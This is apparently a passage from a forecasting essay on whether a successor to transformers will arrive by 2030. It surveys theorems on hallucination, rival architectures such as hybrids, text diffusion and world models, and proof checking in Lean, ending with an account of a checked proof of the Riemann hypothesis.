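A design that needs different hardware would take much longer to reach practice. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Hardware makers want an application that will last more than three years, so they would probably wait for strong evidence before starting. If such a design proved itself at the end of 2027, its chips would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030, and companies would still have to manufacture them in large numbers. A paradigm in wide use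 by January 2030 will therefore almost certainly run on today's matrix-multiplying chips or their direct successors. This favours new training goals, new kinds of layer and added checkers over brain-like chips and other radical designs.

### Has the founding paper already appeared?

January 2030 is about three years away. Seven ideas in the table reached mass use, all between 2012 and 2025, and four of them were more than four years old at the time. If the next paradigm takes about as long as they did, the chance that its founding paper is already published is 4/7, or 57%. If we measure the transformer's lag to ChatGPT instead of Google Search, the chance is 5/7, or 71%.

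The estimate could be higher for two reasons. Attention and chain-of-thought reasoning moved quickly because developers added them to systems that already worked, whereas a successor to language models has to replace such a system. Brooks was also right in 2018 that the papers behind the next big thing already existed. However, AI systems that help with research could shorten the lag. A sample of seven hand-picked ideas can't support a precise figure, but somewhere between 65% and 85% seems reasonable. If a new design moved as quickly as the transformer did from paper to Google Search, it could be published as late as mid-2027 and still arrive in time.

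If the paper behind a 2030 paradigm has already been published, forecasting that paradigm mostly means predicting which published design will succeed. That involves more of what Armstrong and Sotala call grind and less insight, so it should be easier to date. LeCun's 2022 proposal, state space models and text diffusion are all old enough to qualify. The successful design would also have to show strong results in fairly large models by about 2028, so observers would have something to check well before 2030.

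It is hard to tell early which ideas will succeed. Lazowska recalls that the 1995 committee, which included leading computer scientists, failed to foresee the commercial rise of the World Wide Web, data mining and speech recognition, although researchers had been working on all three. In 2017 the capsule paper had a more famous author than the transformer paper, but transformers became much more widely used.

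## What theory says about errors in any architecture

Any successor to the transformer will have to learn from limited data, and theorists have proved several limits on systems that do so. People often read these proofs as evidence of a flaw in LLMs, or in transformers, that a different architecture could remove. Whether that reading is correct depends on what each proof assumes about the model.

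### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied language models under ideal conditions, in which the world never changes, the training documents contain no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has read, such as what a certain person ate at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It excludes systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can work out by learning a rule.

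The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in what they write, rather than in the confidence they state. If such a model writes each statement in a group with probability z, those statements must each make up, on average, a fraction z of real text. Pre-training pushes models towards this kind of calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new mentions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

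A calibrated model reproduces the pattern, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes belong to people whose birthdays weren't in its training data. It has to guess these and is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it gets roughly 20% of all birthdays wrong even though its training data had no errors. It could avoid these errors by writing only birthdays from its training data, but it would then give no probability to a fifth of the mentions in real text, which would make it a poor predictor.

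In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

This version assumes that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. It doesn't work for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for every right one. That makes the third term 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the lower limit falls below zero. The formula suits facts like the tuna sandwich, where false combinations of people, foods and places vastly outnumber the true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out another problem, which arises under a weaker version of the assumption. The amount subtracted then grows with the size of the training data, so with enough data the theorem no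 longer guarantees any errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, has a version that does work for birthdays. It includes prompts, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. If s is the share of the N training examples that concern a person who appears only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ,

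where δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, N = 100 million and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%. They also prove that some calibrated model does almost as well as the limit allows. For 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so 20% is a good estimate and not just a lower limit.

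Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they are systematic or appear many times in its training data. Authors and indexes usually list the titles of books and articles repeatedly, so invented references must have had another cause, perhaps that the models were too small to store all their training data. Kalai and Vempala suggested that different architectures or training methods might reduce such errors. The best LLMs now rarely invent references in literature reviews, so this improvement came without a change of paradigm.

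### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of every kind by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. The judging test draws half its statements from real text, which contains no errors, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it would write the statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the share of statements it misjudges, then

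err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, because there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold of 1/|E| and the share of real text that does.

The proof takes only a few steps. Half of the test comes from real text and half from E, so 2m is the sum of two quantities:

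- the share of real text that lies below the threshold
- the share of the errors in E that lie above it.

The model writes each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the second quantity is less than the probability that it writes one of them. The first quantity differs by δ from the share of the model's output that lies below the threshold. This below-threshold output consists of errors and valid statements. The valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, because the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives 2m ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same inequality.

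If δ is zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements about birthdays must therefore get at least 19.5% of birthdays wrong when it writes. Training tends to make δ small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold could predict text better by scaling those probabilities down or up, and training would make that change. According to MIT lecture notes (2026), |V|/|E| is generally small too.

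The inequality does not depend on how the network works. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any model that learns the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. It therefore also applies to text diffusion models, which fill in many words at once.

Architecture can still affect m. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" both times. It must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Attention lets a transformer use the pronoun as well, which removes errors that no amount of data could have removed from the trigram model.

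### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the others. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on the other 40, but if it guesses, it averages 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

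"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. On SimpleQA, accuracy alone ranks o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gives many more wrong answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a penalty for wrong answers, set so that guessing improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above a chosen level. Some human exams have worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper argues that mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, should adopt the rule, because adding a few hallucination tests would achieve little as long as all the others reward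 guessing.

This argument shows how a model can get a high score, but not how much of today's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. Two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 offer some evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pre-training but less closely after reinforcement learning, as Raza Habib also described in 2024. If developers optimise any successor, such as a world model or a hybrid system, for tests that punish abstention, they will train it to guess too.

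### A proof that every model must fail somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion with a different argument. They define a hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to each question. They then list all possible questions and all the models in some collection, such as every model that runs in a reasonable time. They choose the ground truth last, so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on.

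| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

However long a list of models is, the true answers to an endless series of questions could make every model on it wrong infinitely often. If answers can be any text, the true answer to question k can differ from the answers of the first k models. The first model is then wrong about every question, the second about every question from the second on, and so on.

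Xu and colleagues are right that the result holds "regardless of model architecture", because the proof assumes only that a model is a computer program. This generality also makes the theorem a poor guide to practice. It shows that any set of models would all fail in some imaginable world, but nobody chose the facts of the real world to make our models fail.

Their list of hard problems is more useful in practice. Some questions need more computation than a model can do. There are 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 characters that use only two different characters, which is more than a thousand trillion, and no system can write them all out quickly. Some logic puzzles probably also need too much computation, though proving it would require settling a famous open problem in computer science. A new architecture would face the same limits.

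### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) objected to the conclusions other writers had drawn from the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They accept a slightly stronger form of the theorem, in which every possible model is wrong on infinitely many questions about the same ground truth. But they point out that the probability of users asking any of those questions can be tiny. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, but users will meet an error less than once in a million questions.

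They then prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method makes the probability of an error as small as we like, whatever the ground truth is. Their method is a "rote memoriser" that stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. Short questions come up often, so with enough data it will have stored nearly all the questions that people ask.

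The formula requires more than 27²¹ examples, or about 10³⁰, to cover questions of up to 20 characters written with 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this is an enormous amount of data and show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. Although they don't propose the memoriser as a practical system, it convincingly shows that a model can make infinitely many errors without making them often. When a model does make errors often enough to matter, the cause must be its data, its training method or the limits on its computation.

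Kalai and Vempala's result is consistent with the argument about birthdays because it concerns facts that the data have not yet covered, whereas the memoriser succeeds by eventually seeing the answer to nearly every question it will get. If many facts are rare, the group of uncovered facts shrinks slowly as the data grow. In many kinds of data, a constant share of the items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection is.

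### Avoiding errors by saying less

A third line of work concerns whether a system can learn to write only valid statements from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat this as a game. A language here is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one from a list of languages that the player can consult, then reveals its strings one by one. After each, the player must produce an unrevealed string from the language, and never finds out whether the answer was right. The player succeeds if every answer is correct from some point on.

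They proved that one strategy succeeds for every list, even an infinite one. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that a player who must instead name the language cannot always succeed, even when the candidates are quite simple. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the strategy. The player keeps candidate languages that contain every string revealed so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. The player then takes a new string from a language far along the chain. After enough rounds, the true language is in the chain and every language further along lies inside it, so the player's strings belong to the true language.

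Avoiding errors in this way can leave out part of the language. Suppose there are two candidate languages, all strings and all strings of even length. A player who produces only strings of even length will never be wrong, but if the true language is all strings, the player will never produce one of odd length. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a system could avoid errors and still cover the whole language.

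*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most lists of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can learn from valid examples alone to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. The proof doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, though a very unusual design might fall outside the class. Because a model counts as failing if it could ever produce a single invalid string, however improbable, the theorem implies nothing about how often errors occur.

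Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a system can avoid errors and cover the whole language, for any list, if its training data include invalid strings labelled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training can play this role. Developers can make this change to the data with any architecture that learns from feedback.

### What the proofs assume

| Result | What it requires of the model | What removes the limit |
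|---|---|---|
| Facts seen once (Kalai and Vempala) | Its writing matches the frequencies of real text | Abstaining, or looking facts up |
| Writing compared with judging (Kalai and colleagues) | No requirement, but the limit is weak if δ is large | Abstaining, or better judgement |
| Test scoring (Kalai and colleagues) | No requirement | A penalty for wrong answers |
| Ground truth that contradicts every model (Xu and colleagues) | It is a computer program | Abstaining, or information from outside the training examples |
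| No errors and full coverage (Kalavasis and colleagues) | It belongs to a broad class that includes next-token predictors | Examples of errors, or narrower coverage |

None of these results depends on the transformer. Kalai and Vempala write that their limit has "nothing to do with the transformer" or with data quality, and in a 2025 talk Kalai described hallucinations as "not mysterious failures of architecture or reasoning". Citing these theorems as a reason to replace transformers is therefore a misreading. The trigram example supports a more limited claim, that a particular architecture can add errors of its own, but using it against transformers would require identifying something they cannot represent.

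The theorems do not show that LLMs must keep making errors, either. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pre-trained. They describe a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Their limit does not apply to this system because it does not try to imitate the distribution of text, but it can answer few questions.

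### Abstaining, looking things up and checking

A system can avoid errors on facts it doesn't know by declining to answer, but only if the test lets it skip enough questions. Suppose 20% of the questions on a test are about birthdays the model never saw. A perfect system that must answer 80% of the questions can skip exactly those and make no errors. If it must answer 90 of every 100 questions, it has to guess on at least 10, so at least 11% of its answers will be wrong, apart from lucky guesses. No architecture can do better without outside information. A test of whether a new system makes a tenth as many errors therefore has to use questions and a required share of answers that make that improvement possible.

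A system can look up the facts it is missing, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues no longer applies to one that can consult a search engine or run code. Xu and colleagues consider it an open question how well this works at scale. Kalai and colleagues caution that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help with miscalculations.

Checking works best when the system has all the information it needs. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors in a summary or translation of a given document, because a system that can detect a mismatch with the source can discard the faulty version. Mathematics is similar, since a proof checker can reject an invalid step whatever kind of model wrote it. Errors are harder to detect where no such checker exists. Xu and colleagues argue that a model cannot remove all of its own errors by reviewing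 its answers, though their proof again concerns the worst case and does not rule out large reductions in errors.

### What a new architecture could change

No architecture can supply an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, that is missing from its data, or finish a computation that takes longer than the time available. It also cannot stop guessing from raising scores on a test that rewards guessing. These limits would apply to LeCun's world models and to brain-like chips as much as to ChatGPT. A system trained for some goal other than predicting text would not have to be calibrated, and post-training already moves LLMs away from that requirement, but such a system still could not supply a birthday missing from its data.

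A new architecture could reduce errors where the data contain what the system needs but the system fails to use it. These include errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, on facts that appear many times, and in long arguments where every step follows from the one before. They also include the errors that Hu and colleagues found in models that answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. A better architecture might also distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses more accurately, so it could abstain when unsure while withholding fewer correct answers.

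Most reasoning errors belong to this second group. Except on problems that need too much computation, the theorems set no minimum error rate for reasoning from stated premises, so a tenfold reduction in errors is possible in principle, including for improved LLMs. A forecaster who expects the gain to come from a new architecture therefore needs evidence that transformers, like trigram models, have limits that more data and training cannot remove.

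## What the rival approaches have shown so far

Theorists have found that transformers have a weakness in state tracking, which means following a series of changes and knowing how things stand at the end. More data would not remove this weakness. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) gives a short program as an example. The program sets a, b and c to 3, 1 and 2, swaps a and c, and then reads the entry at position a in a list from earlier in the text. To predict the result, a model has to carry out the swap and then find the right entry.

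A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes each token. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no such network can track values through arbitrarily long series of changes in those steps. A reasoning model can get round this by writing down the values after every change, so the weakness doesn't prevent it from reaching any particular answer. Still, the weakness is a good reason to try layers with a better memory.

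### Layers with a running memory

In the simplest state space layer, the running memory is a single number, h, and the update is

hₜ = α hₜ₋₁ + γ xₜ,

where xₜ stands for the new token, γ sets how strongly it counts and α sets how much of the old memory remains. In Mamba-2, α always lies between 0 and 1, so old content can only fade. That makes it hard to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A memory that starts at 1 and changes sign at every 1 would solve the problem, but it needs α = −1. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, use complex numbers, which can rotate the memory as well as shrink it, and half a turn is the same as multiplying by −1. Their model solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly where Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

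With 1.5 billion weights, Mamba-3 beat a transformer by an average of 2.2 percentage points on language tests. But its designers mainly wanted to make models more efficient to run. Their headline result is that Mamba-3 predicts text as well as Mamba-2 with a memory half the size, and so in about half the time.

A fixed-size memory has to discard details as the text grows. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Falcon Mamba, a model with no attention, on a benchmark of questions about long texts. It scored 68% on texts of about 4,000 tokens, 5% at 32,000 and 0% at 64,000. Hybrids keep some attention layers so they can still look up exact wording.

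Merrill and colleagues also ran the best controlled comparison of a hybrid with a transformer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had already trained a transformer called Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. The researchers built a model of almost the same size, trained it on nearly the same data, and replaced three out of four attention layers with a layer whose memory is a matrix S:

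Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

Here k works like a label for the content v. The layer multiplies what it had stored under that label by α(1 − 2β) and adds the new content. Since α and β lie between 0 and 1, that factor lies between −1 and 1, so the layer can keep old content, erase it or flip its sign.

The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. The table shows the scores just before the models were trained to follow instructions.

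| Test | Transformer | Hybrid | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.6% | 55.1% | −1% |
| Programming | 30.9% | 32.4% | −2% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 66.2% | 70.0% | −11% |
| MMLU Pro, harder exam questions | 37.2% | 41.7% | −7% |
| LBPP, less common programming problems | 17.7% | 16.8% | +1% |
| Questions about texts of 64,000 tokens | 70.9% | 85.0% | −48% |

Only the result on long texts is large, and part of it comes from preparing the model for long inputs in a different way. With the method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9%, which cuts errors by about a fifth. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the transformer did slightly better. A tenfold reduction in errors would be a 90% cut, and the largest gain on the mathematics, science, exam and programming tests was 11%.

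Better state tracking may not have produced these gains. Merrill and colleagues also trained small models with a version of the layer that cannot flip the sign of its memory and so lacks the theoretical advantage. These models learned language about as well. The researchers acknowledge that some other property of the layer might explain the improvement.

Li and Merrill then compared the two models' predictions token by token. The hybrid gave the right word about 4% more probability for nouns, main verbs and other content words, and about 2% more for words like "the" and "of". Its advantage nearly vanished where the text repeated an earlier passage. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) reports that hybrids beat both pure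 designs on tasks chosen to need both abilities, including tasks that differed from the training examples.

Hybrids therefore have a modest advantage at equal size, and a larger one in training and running costs. A company could spend the savings from cheaper training on a larger model, which might be more accurate, but that would be ordinary progress for LLMs.

### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts with a row of hidden positions. It predicts a token for each one, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, and uses these to improve its predictions for the rest. After a few dozen rounds the answer is complete.

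Supporters of diffusion models argue that these models can use the text on both sides of a gap, while an ordinary LLM has to choose each word before generating what follows. Shen Nie and colleagues (2025), who built the diffusion model LLaDA, tested this by giving models one line of a famous Chinese poem and asking for the next line or the previous one. LLaDA was better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at recalling the previous line, but GPT-4o was far better at recalling the next. On general tests, LLaDA did about as well as a version of Llama 3 with the same number of weights.

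The poem test shows that the order of training matters for some kinds of recall, but not that diffusion models reason more reliably. Reasoning models can already reconsider an early step by writing a correction later in the same answer.

The main advantage so far is speed. Raschka estimates that these models may need only 20 to 60 rounds to write a 2,000-token answer, which takes an ordinary LLM 2,000 steps. Google announced in 2025 that its experimental Gemini Diffusion generated text faster than any earlier Google model, but on benchmarks it only matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap LLM. *ParallelBench*, a study Raschka cites, found that filling in many positions at once can badly damage quality. More rounds repair the damage but use up the time saved. Raschka adds that these models have more difficulty using tools such as a calculator halfway through an answer, because they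 do not write a chain of steps in order.

### Scoring whole answers

An energy-based model takes a question x and a possible answer y and computes one number, the energy E(x, y). Training makes the energy low for answers that fit the question and high for those that do not. To produce an answer, the system starts with a random one and improves it repeatedly:

y ← y − η × (slope of E with respect to y),

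where η is the size of each step. It stops when the energy no longer falls.

LeCun has long favoured energy-based models. Supporters point out that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. One repeated digit makes a completed Sudoku wrong, and a score for the whole grid, called its energy, can reflect the mistake wherever it is. An LLM chooses its tokens one at a time, and nothing in the basic procedure measures whether the last step of an argument contradicts the first. An energy-based system could also spend more rounds searching for answers to harder questions, and decline to answer when it finds none with low energy.

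*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, by Alexi Gladstone and colleagues (2025), is the leading experiment on text. Its models improved up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as the researchers increased data, size or computing power. Extra rounds of computation improved next-token predictions by up to 29%, whereas rerunning an ordinary transformer on the same input doesn't change its prediction. But the models were small, and each prediction took several times as much computation.

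The text models also scored possible next tokens, not complete answers. The experiment therefore supports the idea of improving a prediction in rounds, but it did not test whether scoring a whole argument prevents mistakes. An LLM can also imitate whole-argument scoring by writing several answers and using a separate model to score each one.

### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's company is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, describes as based in Paris. Some companies build world models that generate images of what will happen next. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes predictions in a more abstract form:

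1. A network called an encoder turns a video clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content.
2. Training hides part of the clip, and a second network predicts the embedding of the hidden part from the visible part.
3. Training reduces the difference between the predicted embedding and the real one.
4. To choose an action, the system predicts the embedding that each possible action would lead to and picks the action that comes closest to its goal.

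The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. At a major machine-learning conference in July 2026, Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued that this gives the design a built-in advantage over world models that generate images (reported in Leiphone, *AI is moving into the real world, and world models are indispensable*, 2026).

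LeCun thinks the same approach would improve reasoning. A system that predicts the results of several plans can compare them before acting, whereas he sees an LLM as continuing a text. The Chinese magazine *World Science* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that supports part of his case. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly as soon as it needed a detour, which suggests that it had learned common sequences of turns rather than a usable map. The model was small and trained on a narrow kind of data, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems.

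Most results so far are about video and robots. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using it picked up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the test has little to do with reasoning through long arguments.

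VL-JEPA, from a group that included LeCun and Fung, takes an image and a question and predicts the embedding of the answer, which a small network turns into words only when a user needs them. It performed better than an ordinary token-writing model with the same image encoder and training data, while using half as many trainable weights. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture, it did about as well as older vision-language models. It had only 1.6 billion weights, so the results show that the design is efficient, but not that it is more truthful.

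AMI Labs has not shown a general reasoning system. In September its vice-president for world models said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. The company and its partners have explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. To meet the January 2030 deadline that LeCun set at Davos, AMI Labs or somebody else would have to progress in about three years from controlling robot arms and answering questions about pictures to doing the work that people now give to chatbots.

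According to *World Science*, Melanie Mitchell, who catalogued the fallacies behind past AI predictions, thinks "world model" has become a name for whatever current AI lacks. In her view, researchers do not agree on what such a model should represent, and they do not know whether representing the physical world would produce general intelligence.

### Small networks that revise their answers

Two very small models caused excitement in 2025 by solving ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million weights, has two linked networks that its inventors compared to slow and fast processes in the brain. It produces an answer, then repeatedly feeds it back into itself to improve it.

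The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, tested HRM in August 2025 and published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of the test, compared with the 41% its inventors had reported on public ones. The foundation then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Replacing the two linked networks, which had made HRM look like a new architecture, with a plain transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the gain came from the loop in which the model revised its own answer, especially during training, and from extra training puzzles made by rotating and recolouring the originals.

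The Tiny Recursive Model took this further, with a single two-layer network and about a quarter as many weights. It updates its internal notes based on the question and its current answer, then updates the answer based on the notes, and repeats this up to 16 times. Raschka reports that reducing the network from four layers to two raised its accuracy on hard Sudokus from 79.5% to 87.4%, and that training took about two days and cost less than $500. The model scored about 45% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 8% on the harder second version, ahead of several much larger LLMs of early 2025.

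The tiny model's lead was brief. In December 2025 the foundation verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the first version. The tiny model still costs far less per puzzle, but its training includes the worked examples of the test puzzles. Its lasting contribution may be the loop, which designers could add to a larger system.

### A design modelled on the brain

*The Dragon Hatchling*, published by the AI company Pathway in September 2025, describes a model made of many simple artificial neurons, only about one in twenty of which are active for any token. When two neurons are active in succession, the connection between them becomes stronger for the rest of the text, much like the neuroscience rule that "cells that fire together wire together". These connections store what the model has read so far, in place of the growing record that a transformer keeps.

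Pathway hopes that such a system will reason over very long periods and keep learning while in use. It also argues that the system is easier for people to inspect, because individual connections often correspond to recognisable ideas. In the paper, models of up to about a billion weights learned text roughly as well as a transformer of GPT-2's 2019 design, which is a reasonable start but not a gain in accuracy.

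Pathway has since reported that a version of the system solved about 97% of a set of very hard Sudokus, on which several LLMs from early 2025 scored close to zero without tools. But an LLM can write an ordinary program that solves Sudokus every time. The comparison measures what a network can do without such help, and users care more about what the whole system gets right.

### Do any of them hallucinate less?

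None of these results shows fewer hallucinations at the scale of the leading models. Most of the experiments measure next-token prediction, speed, exam questions or puzzles. The best comparisons involve models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Merrill and colleagues list hybrids trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, but even these are small, with at most 9 billion active weights. The VL-JEPA result concerns imagined objects in pictures, and the new design only matched the models it was compared with.

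| Approach | Best result against a comparable model | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids with a running memory | 7% to 11% fewer errors on exam and science questions at 7 billion weights | Training cost, long texts |
| Text diffusion | Matches small LLMs | Speed |
| Energy-based models | Better next-token prediction with extra computation, in small models | Accuracy, at a higher cost |
| Joint-embedding world models | Beats a matched vision-language model with half the trainable weights | Efficiency, robot control |
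| Tiny recursive models | Beat larger LLMs of early 2025 on ARC puzzles | Cost on one kind of task |
| Pathway's design | Matches a GPT-2-style transformer at up to a billion weights | Memory, in principle |

Some developers may have better results that they haven't published. Google does not publish Gemini 4 Carbon's full design, so outsiders can't rule out that a new kind of layer contributed to its low hallucination rate. But no published comparison comes near a tenfold gain in reliability, so a forecaster who expects one of these approaches to deliver that is relying on an argument about how the approach works.

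### How a proof checker works

Language models joined to checkers have much stronger results. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof written in its formal language and expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. It accepts a step only if the step follows from an axiom, a theorem it has already accepted or one of its fixed rules of inference, and only if the proof also establishes every condition that the rule requires.

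Suppose a model infers y = z from xy = xz. This inference fails when x is zero, so the cancellation theorem in Lean's library requires a proof that x is not zero. If the model hasn't supplied one, Lean's kernel rejects the step, however convincing the rest of the argument is. The model then gets an error message and can try again.

A proof checker makes a model's mistakes less harmful because the system can discard them. Suppose that a model's proof attempts succeed 5% of the time. Without a checker, about 19 of every 20 proofs would be wrong. With one, the system can make 100 attempts and keep whatever passes. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake. But if they all fail, the system returns no proof instead of a false one. In the terms of selective prediction,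 the checker reduces coverage (the share of problems answered) and keeps risk (the error rate among those answers) close to zero.

The leading AI systems for mathematics have used Lean for some time. Lean's own timeline includes Google DeepMind's system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a hard American university contest.

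### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians have extended the function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. The hypothesis says that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly ½. Much of number theory depends on the hypothesis because the zeros control how prime numbers are spread out.

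Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge published only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account of how an expert guided the model through months of repeated work.

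No group of referees could have checked the proof by hand. If Claude had made only one fatal mistake per million lines on average, and none had been caught, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about e⁻¹⁷, or one in 24 million. The kernel's job was to find every such mistake, and the final version contained none.

The next day the Lean community certified the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) sets out four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, had published eight days earlier. Each deals with a different way a checked proof could mislead people.

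| What could go wrong | How the community ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's definition |
| The checker has a bug | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof |

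An added axiom could also let an invalid proof pass, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the proof took much less work than finding it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

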